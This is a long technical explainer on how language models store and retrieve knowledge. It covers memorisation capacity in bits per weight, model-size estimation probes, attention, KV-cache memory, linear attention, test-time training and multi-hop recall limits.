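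Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these sources contain up to 20.5 billion words, so their comparison holds only if the text averages fewer than 0.7 bits of fact per word, which is a guess. The 14 billion figure also assumes ideal training, in which the model sees each fact 1,000 times, and most facts on the internet don't appear that often.

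### When the data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised until their capacity was full, and then unintended memorisation fell as they began to generalise. The researchers call this change "grokking", though the word more often refers to a delayed jump in test accuracy. Around the same point, they saw double descent, in which error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again. They suggest this happens because a model without room to store each example separately has to use what the examples share.

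The rise is the odd part, because it means that more data can make a model worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains it with a linear model whose error can be calculated exactly. Suppose the model has $d$ weights and trains on $n$ noisy examples with random inputs. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise and $r^2$ the squared length of the true weight vector. The expected error on new examples, leaving out their own noise, is

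$$r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\quad\text{for } n<d-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\quad\text{for } n>d+1$$

With 100 weights, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 10$, this gives:

| Training examples | Error from missing data | Error from fitting noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
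| 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With 50 examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest one. Near 100 examples, there is hardly any choice left, and the model can fit every example, noise included, only with very large weights that give very inaccurate predictions on new inputs. With 200, the model can't fit all the noise, most of which averages out.

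*Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) notes that the same peak can appear when the data stay fixed and the model grows, or during a long training run. The peak has little practical effect on large language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because ordinary training methods such as early stopping suppress it. A model trained on 2,000 times more text than it can store would be far past the peak anyway.

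### Estimating the size of closed models

Companies often keep the number of weights in their models secret. If each weight holds a limited amount of information, a model that knows more obscure facts should have more weights. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tried to estimate the number of weights this way, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The answer to many of them is the year an institution was founded, which nobody can work out by reasoning. Even if a model can narrow the year down to the last five centuries, it still needs about 9 bits to identify the exact year.

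The capacity limit alone is no use for estimating a closed model's size, because 1,400 facts at nine bits each make 12,600 bits, which 6,300 weights could hold at 2 bits each. The estimates come instead from a line fitted to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Along this line, accuracy rises by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Using the line to estimate a closed model's size assumes that its developer trained it on a similar mix of text and that it gives the answers it has stored.

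On that slope, losing 5 percentage points halves the estimated size, and a model can easily lose 5 points by declining to answer. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus without extended reasoning fall from about 1.3 trillion weights for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Bojie Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models.

The first version of the study estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion weights. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two serious problems. First, the scoring subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative total for a level to zero, which the paper said it did not do. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more. The line relating score to size became flatter as a result, which inflated the size estimates at its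 upper end. Second, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, for instance where several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion weights, which Sturgeon and Chan don't consider reliable either.

In reply, Bojie Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion weights, depending on the scoring and fitting choices, and conceded that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval is probably too narrow, because only two of the calibration points are at about a trillion weights or more.

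Comparisons between open models show that in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicts factual knowledge better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support this, since the capacity of models with 32 experts fell by only a factor of 1.3 while they used 8.8% of their weights at a time.

Among open models of the same size released between 2023 and 2026, Bojie Li found no clear improvement in recall of rare facts. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at constant size. The result on facts held up in every check that Sturgeon and Chan ran on the first version of the paper. Developers have apparently improved reasoning without increasing the number of facts a model can store, which is some evidence that the two are partly separable. But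 developers also have less reason to train models on rare facts, so their choice of data may partly explain the lack of improvement.

### Does capacity grow faster than the number of weights?

A study from October 2026 appears to contradict all these constants. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object). For each dataset they searched for the smallest width, meaning the length of the residual stream, at which the model got every fact right. The best fit for $N$ facts was

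$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

Quadrupling the number of facts from 12,480 to 49,920 raised the width needed to memorise them only from 16 to 19. In other words, the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width.

Measuring a model by its width leaves out most of its weights, which are in the embedding table, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Every subject and object in this experiment is a single token with its own row in that table. With three relations, $N$ facts need $N/3$ rows. The largest model has about 316,000 weights in the table and 4,617 in its attention and feed-forward layers.

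| Facts | Width | Share of weights outside the table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per weight overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

A 32-bit number can't hold 151.6 bits, so most of the information about the facts must be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues count every weight, capacity levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

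The logarithmic law is compatible with capacity that is linear in the number of weights. The table has about $N/3$ rows of $d$ numbers each, and $d$ grows like $\log N$, so the number of weights grows like $N \log N$. Choosing one of $N/3$ objects for each fact takes $\log_2(N/3)$ bits, so the information in the facts also grows like $N \log N$, and the number of bits per weight approaches a constant.

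The same reasoning applies to a theorem, cited by Basareh and colleagues, that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ weights are enough to memorise $N$ facts. For a million yes-or-no facts, that means about a thousand weights, and each would have to store about a thousand bits. The theorem can hold for weights of unlimited precision, but not for 16-bit weights.

A further experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and made the table smaller. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table had 48 times fewer rows and the model needed a width of 45. Counting all the weights, the first model holds about 2.2 bits per weight and the second about 1.8, so the other layers can take over the storage with a similar number of bits per weight. Basareh and colleagues' own totals don't support their suggestion that language models may have substantially more room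 for knowledge than earlier estimates imply. Real language models have a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row for each new person or place, and the study did not test whether the logarithmic law holds under that condition.

Their training results are better evidence that some measurements are too low. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the models needed far more width, and patterns in the data gave no advantage. With fuller tuning, models needed less width for data in which some facts follow from others (for example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling).

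## Memory that exists only while the model runs

A user tells a language model that her daughter's name is Ines and, several pages later, asks for a birthday poem. The poem can include the name even though none of the model's weights have changed. The name is in run-time memory, which a model builds in its activations as it processes a text.

The running model writes run-time memory in a single pass, whereas a training algorithm writes parametric memory, often over hundreds of exposures to the same fact. Run-time memory normally disappears when the conversation ends. The two also differ in how exactly the model can read them, which for run-time memory depends on the design. Ordinary attention keeps a separate record for every token, whereas some newer layers blend all the tokens into a store of fixed size.

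Zhoubian and colleagues class the separate records as short-term memory and the blended store as long-term, because records pile up until a program has to drop some, while a summary of fixed size can carry traces of text from much further back.

### Reading by similarity

At each position, an attention head compares a query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every position so far and returns a mixture of their values $v_i$:

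$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. In the driving example, France's key is (1, 0) with value +1, and Britain's key is (0.6, 0.8) with value -1. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the query (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0.6, which become weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The result is 0.20, which is further from France's value of +1 than the 0.4 that the linear memory returned. The query (10, 0) points the same way but is ten times as long. Its scores are 10 and 6, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the result is 0.96.

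A long query vector makes the exponential function suppress everything except the best match. If the text had another thousand entries with keys at right angles to this query, they would together receive only about 4% of the weight. The linear memory gave the wrong sign about one time in six when it stored a thousand random pairs in 1,024 dimensions.

Attention is closely related to the Hopfield network, a model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. The original network has $D$ units, each either +1 or -1, and stores patterns in the matrix $W = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, so every pattern is both key and value. To retrieve a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version $q$ and repeatedly replaces it with $\mathrm{sign}(Wq)$. For example, if the only stored pattern is (1, 1, -1, -1) and the input is (1, 1, -1, 1), then $Wq$ is (2, 2, -2, -2), and taking signs repairs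 the last unit. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) describes retrieval as movement across an energy landscape to the nearest low point, where a memory lies. The original network becomes unreliable when it stores more than about 0.14 random patterns per unit.

Modern Hopfield networks use continuous numbers and a different energy function. If the stored patterns are the columns of $X$ and the current state is $\xi$, one update is

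$$\xi_{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer et al., 2020) showed that this update rule is the attention formula. The state is the query, the patterns are the keys, $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a further matrix turns the result into values. The number of patterns these networks can store grows exponentially with the dimension, and a single update usually retrieves a pattern if the patterns are far enough apart.

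The equivalence covers one update, which is all an attention layer performs. It doesn't imply that a trained head retrieves single items, because an update can also settle on an average of many patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the early layers of a trained transformer mostly average over all the patterns, while heads in later layers average over smaller groups.

### Finding what came next

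Some heads do retrieve single items. Suppose a text mentions "Orla Quennell", where each name is one token, and later reaches "Orla" again. An induction head finds the earlier occurrence and predicts "Quennell". This takes two layers:

1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and copies its identity into the residual stream. The position of "Quennell" now also carries the information that "Orla" came before it.
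2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Orla" produces a query that matches positions preceded by "Orla". It finds "Quennell", copies that token's identity and raises its probability.

The same procedure works on random tokens, so it is a good example of an operation that doesn't depend on content. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also get much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models damaged this ability. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

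Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much an exact cue helps. They trained models with about 340 million weights and tested how well the models predicted rare tokens. The ordinary attention model's typical probability for the right token was 0.3% at the token's first mention. At a second mention, it was 1.8% after a different word and 17% after the same word as before.

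They also changed the answers in trivia documents and checked whether the model followed the edited text. The model gave the new answer in 16.4% of cases when the prompt asked the question in the usual way, and in 73.8% when the prompt ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document. The document was in run-time memory both times, so a fact in the context can be as hard to retrieve with the wrong key as a fact in the weights.

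### The size of the attention cache

When a model writes a token, its attention layers need the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The program keeps them in an attention cache, because recomputing them for every new token would be slow. The cache is therefore a buffer in the sense of Kerdels and Peters. If the program deleted the cache, the model could rebuild it from the text.

Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the open-weight models of the same name, publishes the configuration of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights from August 2026. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention. Each of these stores a key and a value for 4 heads, with 256 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, one token adds

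$$16 \times 2 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 65{,}536 \text{ bytes},$$

or 64 KiB. The model's full context of 262,144 tokens takes 16 GiB, about a third as much as its weights at the same precision. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary takes only 18 bits, so the cache uses roughly 29,000 times as much space as the text itself. Nearly all of that space holds the results of computation.

Models vary a lot in how much cache they need per token. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash shares compressed entries between layers, and the part of its cache that keeps growing takes 3.125 KiB per token. Qwen3 8B, an older and smaller model that uses attention in all 36 layers, needs 144 KiB, as Raschka calculates in *kv cache calculations*.

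The other 48 layers of Qwen3.8-27B use a method called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a memory of the same size however long the text is. Each layer has 48 heads, and each head stores a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the matrices in all 48 layers take 72 MiB, as much as the attention cache for 1,152 tokens.

### Writing to a matrix at run time

Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention. Without the softmax, the output of attention is $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q)$, which equals $(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top)\, q$. The model can therefore add each key-value pair to one matrix and forget the individual tokens:

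$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

This is Kohonen and Anderson's associative memory, except that the running model writes it one token at a time. $S$ works like a weight matrix, since the layer multiplies a vector by it, but its numbers depend on the current text. Researchers call such matrices fast weights, which Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on in the early 1990s. Training still sets the slow weights that determine the keys and values each token produces.

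Simply adding pairs makes it hard to change a memory. If a text first gives France the value +1 and later -1, the sum returns 0. The delta rule reads the old value first and writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, reading now returns exactly -1. But the rule favours recent information. Writing France and then Britain, whose keys overlap, gives $S$ = (0.04, -1.28), which returns -1 for Britain but only 0.04 for France. Presenting the two pairs repeatedly would bring the matrix to (1, -2), the exact memory from before, but a text usually states a fact only once. Many designs, including Gated DeltaNet, also multiply the old matrix by a forget gate slightly below 1. A constant gate of 0.99 would leave less than 1% of a memory after 500 tokens.

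The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, with $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. A layer that uses it therefore trains a small linear model while the large model runs. Titans, an architecture that Google researchers presented at the start of 2025, replaces the matrix $S$ with a small neural network and trains that network on the incoming text. When the network predicts a value badly from its key, the gradient, which the researchers call surprise, is larger and changes the memory more.

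In their survey, Zhoubian and colleagues list several successors. Nested Learning (2025) updates different modules at different speeds, In-Place TTT (2026) changes weights in feed-forward layers, and Gated DeltaNet-2 (2026) handles erasing and writing separately. They warn that memories trained by gradient descent at run time can drift or become unstable.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with 3 billion weights could find a pass-key hidden in long texts. One model had full attention. The others could use ordinary attention only within a window of about 8,000 tokens (8K), and relied on a fixed-size memory, if they had one, to carry information further. TTT-E2E is the researchers' own method, and TTT-KVB resembles Titans.

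| Length of text | Full attention | Window only, no other memory | Gated DeltaNet | TTT-KVB | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 16K | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 32K | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 64K | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 128K | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Each time the text doubles in length, the scores of the fixed-size methods fall by about half or more. A model that found the pass-key only when it was inside the window would score 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06. The fixed-size memories apparently added nothing on this test.

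Lack of space does not fully explain this. In a simpler task, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave small models a list of random key-value pairs and asked for the values. A state of $S$ numbers could return about $S/32$ of them. Each value was one of 4,096 tokens, or 12 bits, so the state held about 0.4 bits per number. That is well below the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts learned in training, but the state receives each pair only once. At this rate, the state of a single layer in one of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models should hold about 3,600 pairs. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained one layer of that size directly on the task, it returned 3,442 out of 4,096 values with the delta rule and 3,018 with plain addition.

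Ordinary training doesn't develop this ability. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave pretrained models a passage of 2,048 tokens and tested how well they predicted each token of an exact copy. The model with ordinary attention predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly. The delta-rule model predicted 56%, not much better than its roughly 50% on text it had never seen. After extra training on copying, the delta-rule model reached 99.8% on passages twice as long, but its accuracy on unseen text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Only about 1.7% of the tokens in their sample of ordinary text were the second half of a rare word pair that had already appeared, so such text provides little practice in exact recall. Repeating some sentences in the training text and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context closed much of the gap, with a smaller loss of accuracy on unseen text.

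*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that have both an attention cache and a fixed-size state. The researchers let each model read a text, then deleted one of the two memories before asking a question. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items from a list or a small dictionary when they had only the attention cache, but their accuracy was zero when they had only the fixed-size state.

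Instructions about how to answer gave the opposite result. When a text contained "Answer only in French", a model with only the fixed-size state answered a greeting with "Bonjour!". With only the attention cache, it answered in English, but it could still name French as the language it was supposed to use.

The fixed-size state also produced false memories. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the models wrongly accepted "sleep" as one of the words. They also accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state apparently kept the general meaning and the parts of words but not which combinations had occurred.

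Deleting a memory puts a model in a condition that did not occur in training, which could itself cause errors. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one text with the fixed-size state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first text, in the language requested in the second. Since a single layer can learn to recall thousands of pairs, the zero score probably reflects how training divided the work within these models.

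A fixed-size state has an advantage besides limiting memory use. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) explains that recurrent layers can follow a long series of ordered updates, such as a pointer that keeps moving. A transformer with a fixed number of layers has trouble doing this. A hybrid can track the pointer with its recurrent layers and use attention to look up the item it points to. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) keeps the recurrent design and adds a small store of exact key-value pairs for items that shouldn't be compressed into the state.

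### Learning from examples in the prompt

Given "apple: pomme, dog: chien, house:", a language model will probably continue with "maison". This ability is usually called in-context learning, and OpenAI's researchers drew attention to it in GPT-3 in 2020. Here the French word comes from the weights, and the examples only indicate which task to do. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely lowered performance on many classification tasks, which suggests that models often use the examples only to recognise a familiar task. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models could follow labels that contradicted what they had learned in training, so the examples must sometimes do more than identify a familiar task.

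One well-known explanation is that the model performs gradient descent during the forward pass. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how a layer of linear attention can do this. Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$ with a linear model $w \cdot x$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error with learning rate $\eta$ gives

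$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The expression on the right is linear attention, with $x_i$ as the keys, $y_i$ as the values and $x$ as the query. For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and $\eta$ = 0.2, the prediction for $x$ = 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. This is correct for the rule $y = 2x$, which both pairs follow, although 6 appears in neither pair.

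The algebra is right, but it proves only that a layer could carry out gradient descent. A softmax head returns a weighted average of its values, so it can't produce 6 from 2 and 4 without help from other parts of the network. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected in 2023 that the theory relies on conditions that real language models don't meet. They also pointed out that the order of the examples affects in-context learning, whereas a gradient step on all the examples together gives the same result in any order. Gilad Deutch and colleagues found that some measures of similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent gave untrained models scores comparable to those of trained ones, even though untrained models can't learn in context. Gradient descent therefore describes some small models and purpose-built layers well, but nobody has shown that large language models generally learn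 from a prompt this way.

In-context learning can be memory, computation or learning, depending on the case. An induction head that repeats a name is reading a memory. The prediction of 6 isn't stored anywhere, so the model has to compute it. This also counts as learning in the ordinary sense, because the examples change how the model responds to new inputs. The change disappears with the context, unlike the results of training.

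### Training on the text at hand

In test-time training, the model's weights change while it reads. TTT-E2E, the method that Tandon and colleagues tested, processes a text in batches of about 1,000 tokens. After each batch, the model takes a gradient step on its prediction errors, as it would in training. Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks change. Each of these blocks also has an extra feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned earlier.

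An ordinary model is a poor starting point for this because its training didn't prepare it for further updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore treat each training text as if it were new. The model takes its gradient steps on the text, and an outer training process adjusts the initial weights to improve the model's predictions along the way.

In a model with 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, the method predicted the text of books slightly better than full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found the pass-key only 6% of the time. The updated weights evidently capture much of what helps to predict a book but lose individual details, similar to the way ordinary training loses a fact that appears only once.

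Updating an existing transformer this way takes a lot of computation. Changing the weights that produce keys and values makes the attention cache out of date. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that one training step on all the weights takes as much computation as generating 1.2 tokens for every token in the context. Its method changes only the weights that produce queries, so the cache remains valid. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) avoids repeated gradient steps by calculating the update with a single formula before the model starts to answer.

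For the layers that change, training and running are now the same process, with the same kind of error signal and update. Whoever operates the model decides how long the result lasts. The updated weights are run-time memory if the program discards them after the conversation and restores the originals, but they become parametric memory if it saves them and uses them for the next conversation.

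## Combining facts and steps

To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model needs two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The answer can be written as capital(state(Dallas)). The inner lookup has to finish first, because its result, Texas, is the key for the outer one. Researchers call each lookup a hop and an intermediate result like Texas a bridge entity.

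A database program can repeat such lookups as often as a question requires, using the same tables each time. A transformer goes through its layers once per token, and each lookup takes at least one layer, so the number of layers limits how many lookups can follow one another. The order of the layers also matters, because if the link from Texas to Austin is stored in layer 15 but the model doesn't identify Texas until layer 20, it can't use the link in that forward pass.

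A model could avoid the second lookup by storing a direct link from Dallas to Austin. But as with the full multiplication table, every case would need a separate entry, so each of the more than a thousand cities and towns in Texas would need its own link.

### Tracing the route through Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku does go through Texas, at least in part, since its answer changed to "Sacramento" when Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas activity for California. They decided where to intervene by building an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside a model influence each other and the output on one prompt. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method, which has four steps:

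1. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Few of its units, which they call features, are active at once, and this makes them easier to interpret than the model's own units. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt through the original model and copy its attention patterns into the replacement. Wherever the replacement's activations still differ from the original's, they add an error term that makes up the difference.
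3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The features become the nodes of the graph and the contributions become its edges. The researchers then delete the parts that matter least.
4. They label features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with related meanings by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group. Separately, the word "capital" activates a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Both routes lead to a "say Austin" group.

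Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model finish the sentence with something that isn't a capital. The model therefore represents the place and the kind of answer separately enough that a researcher can change one without changing the other. The separation has limits, because some swaps needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

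The researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But the graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why attention brought information about Dallas to the end of the prompt, and it includes error terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the answer "Austin" doesn't depend only on the step through Texas.

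### When the first fact comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied two-hop recall in six open models, using queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They started from 82,020 queries and removed those that a model could answer without combining facts, for instance if it also gave "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they then compared the queries it got right with those it got wrong despite recalling each fact separately.

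To find where information about John Lennon first appears in the model, the researchers used a method called Patchscopes. It takes the vector from one layer and position and inserts it into a separate prompt, which leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model describes Lennon, the vector carried that information. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked, and its last column gives the results of a further experiment.

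| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine", right answers | Bridge entity at "Imagine", wrong answers | Final answer at "is", right answers | Wrong answers repaired by back-patching at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
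| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62% |

When the six models answered correctly, the final answer appeared in a later layer than the bridge entity in every model, as expected if the lookups happen in order. The layer numbers are weaker evidence that wrong answers come from delay. When the answer was wrong, the bridge entity appeared three layers later than in correct cases in Llama 3 8B, but only 0.2 layers later in Llama 2 7B and slightly earlier in two other models.

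Back-patching tests the delay more directly. The researchers saved the vector at a later layer, put it back into the same position at an earlier layer and let the pass continue from there, so the model used some of its layers twice. A model that had worked out Lennon too late to look up his wife could then look her up when it used those layers again. Across the six models, back-patching at either "Imagine" or "is" corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers without adding new facts. However, Biran and colleagues counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Some corrections may have come from just disturbing a wrong answer, so these figures may overstate how many failures are due to delay.

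*Back Attention* (2025) finds that, in the model it examines, layers 7 to 20 hold the knowledge that turns an entity into its features, and layers 20 to 31 hold the knowledge that combines those features with a relation to get the next entity. In failed two-hop queries, the model picks up the bridge entity's features only at layer 28, so it can use only the knowledge about the second relation stored in layers 28 to 31. It then tends to output the bridge entity itself, which is like answering "Texas" to the Dallas question.

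Longer questions are harder to explain as a chain of lookups. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. By their counts, when Llama 3 8B could recall every fact separately, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions. For GPT-J, the figures were 44%, 27% and 19%.

On two-hop questions, Liu and colleagues found the usual order, with the bridge entity appearing before the final answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, they could read the final answer from the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, but could read the first bridge entity from the subject's name only at layer 5.6. A strict chain of lookups can't produce this order, because the last lookup would need results that didn't exist yet.

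They suggest that early layers recall several likely answers from the wording of the question and that attention in later layers selects among them. For example, if a question asks for an official language, "English" is a fair guess before any lookup. Disturbing early-layer activations at the end of the question reduced GPT-J's performance more than disturbing them at the subject's name. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3 8B, so the better of the two models seems to rely less on such guesses. Both models are small, and as with any probe, finding the answer in an early layer doesn't prove that the model uses it.

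### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory describes the limit on depth more generally. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, with any number of inputs per gate. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow as fast as a fixed power of the input length, but the depth can't grow. TC0 is still fairly powerful, since it includes adding and multiplying whole numbers of any length.

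*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) summarises earlier proofs about transformers. In a single forward pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. If it can write intermediate steps first, it can solve every problem in P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length).

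These results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The model may need to write a number of steps that grows like a power of the input length, so a few sentences of reasoning are not enough for every problem in P. The proofs construct weights that imitate a known algorithm, but they don't show that training would find those weights. Most theorists believe some problems in P are outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

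Written steps help because a layer can otherwise use only results from lower layers. Attention in layer 20, for example, can use only what layers 1 to 19 computed, even at earlier positions. Only a written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the next pass has "Texas" in its input and can use all its layers to find the capital.

Chain of thought is therefore similar to back-patching, and Biran and colleagues expect it to be far more effective for answering such questions. It does pass on less information per step. A token only picks out one entry in the vocabulary, whereas a back-patched vector has thousands of numbers. (Looped models, which run the same layers several times before writing anything, pass on the whole vector.)

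### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Suppose five items, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5, and a text describes a series of swaps. The task is to say where each item ends up.

| Swap positions | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 1 and 2 | B C E D A |
| 2 and 5 | B A E D C |

A model that writes out the arrangement after each swap only has to find the last arrangement and the next instruction, then exchange two letters. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but no line needs more layers than the first.

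A model that must answer immediately has to fit all the swaps into one pass. If each swap took a layer, a model with 64 layers could handle at most 64 swaps. A better method combines swaps before applying them to any items. Together, the first two swaps move the item in position 1 to position 5, the item in 5 to 3, and the item in 3 to 1. The last two move the item in position 1 to 5, the item in 5 to 2, and the item in 2 to 1. Item A therefore goes from 1 to 5 and then to 2, which matches the table.

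Each round of combining halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. The number of layers needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1, the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. If they are right, no fixed number of layers can track five items through texts of every length.

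The number of items also matters. With two items, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a circuit of fixed depth can work out. Such circuits also exist for three and four items.

The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds for practical lengths, because a model with 64 layers might well have room for ten rounds of combining. However, training might not discover this method.

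Combining steps in advance works less well for stored facts. The combined effect of two swaps is a list of five positions, which easily fits in a model's activations, but combining "the state that contains" with "the capital of" produces a list with an entry for every city. So the model has to apply the two relations to Dallas one after the other, unless training has already put the combined result in the weights.

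### Whether written steps add storage

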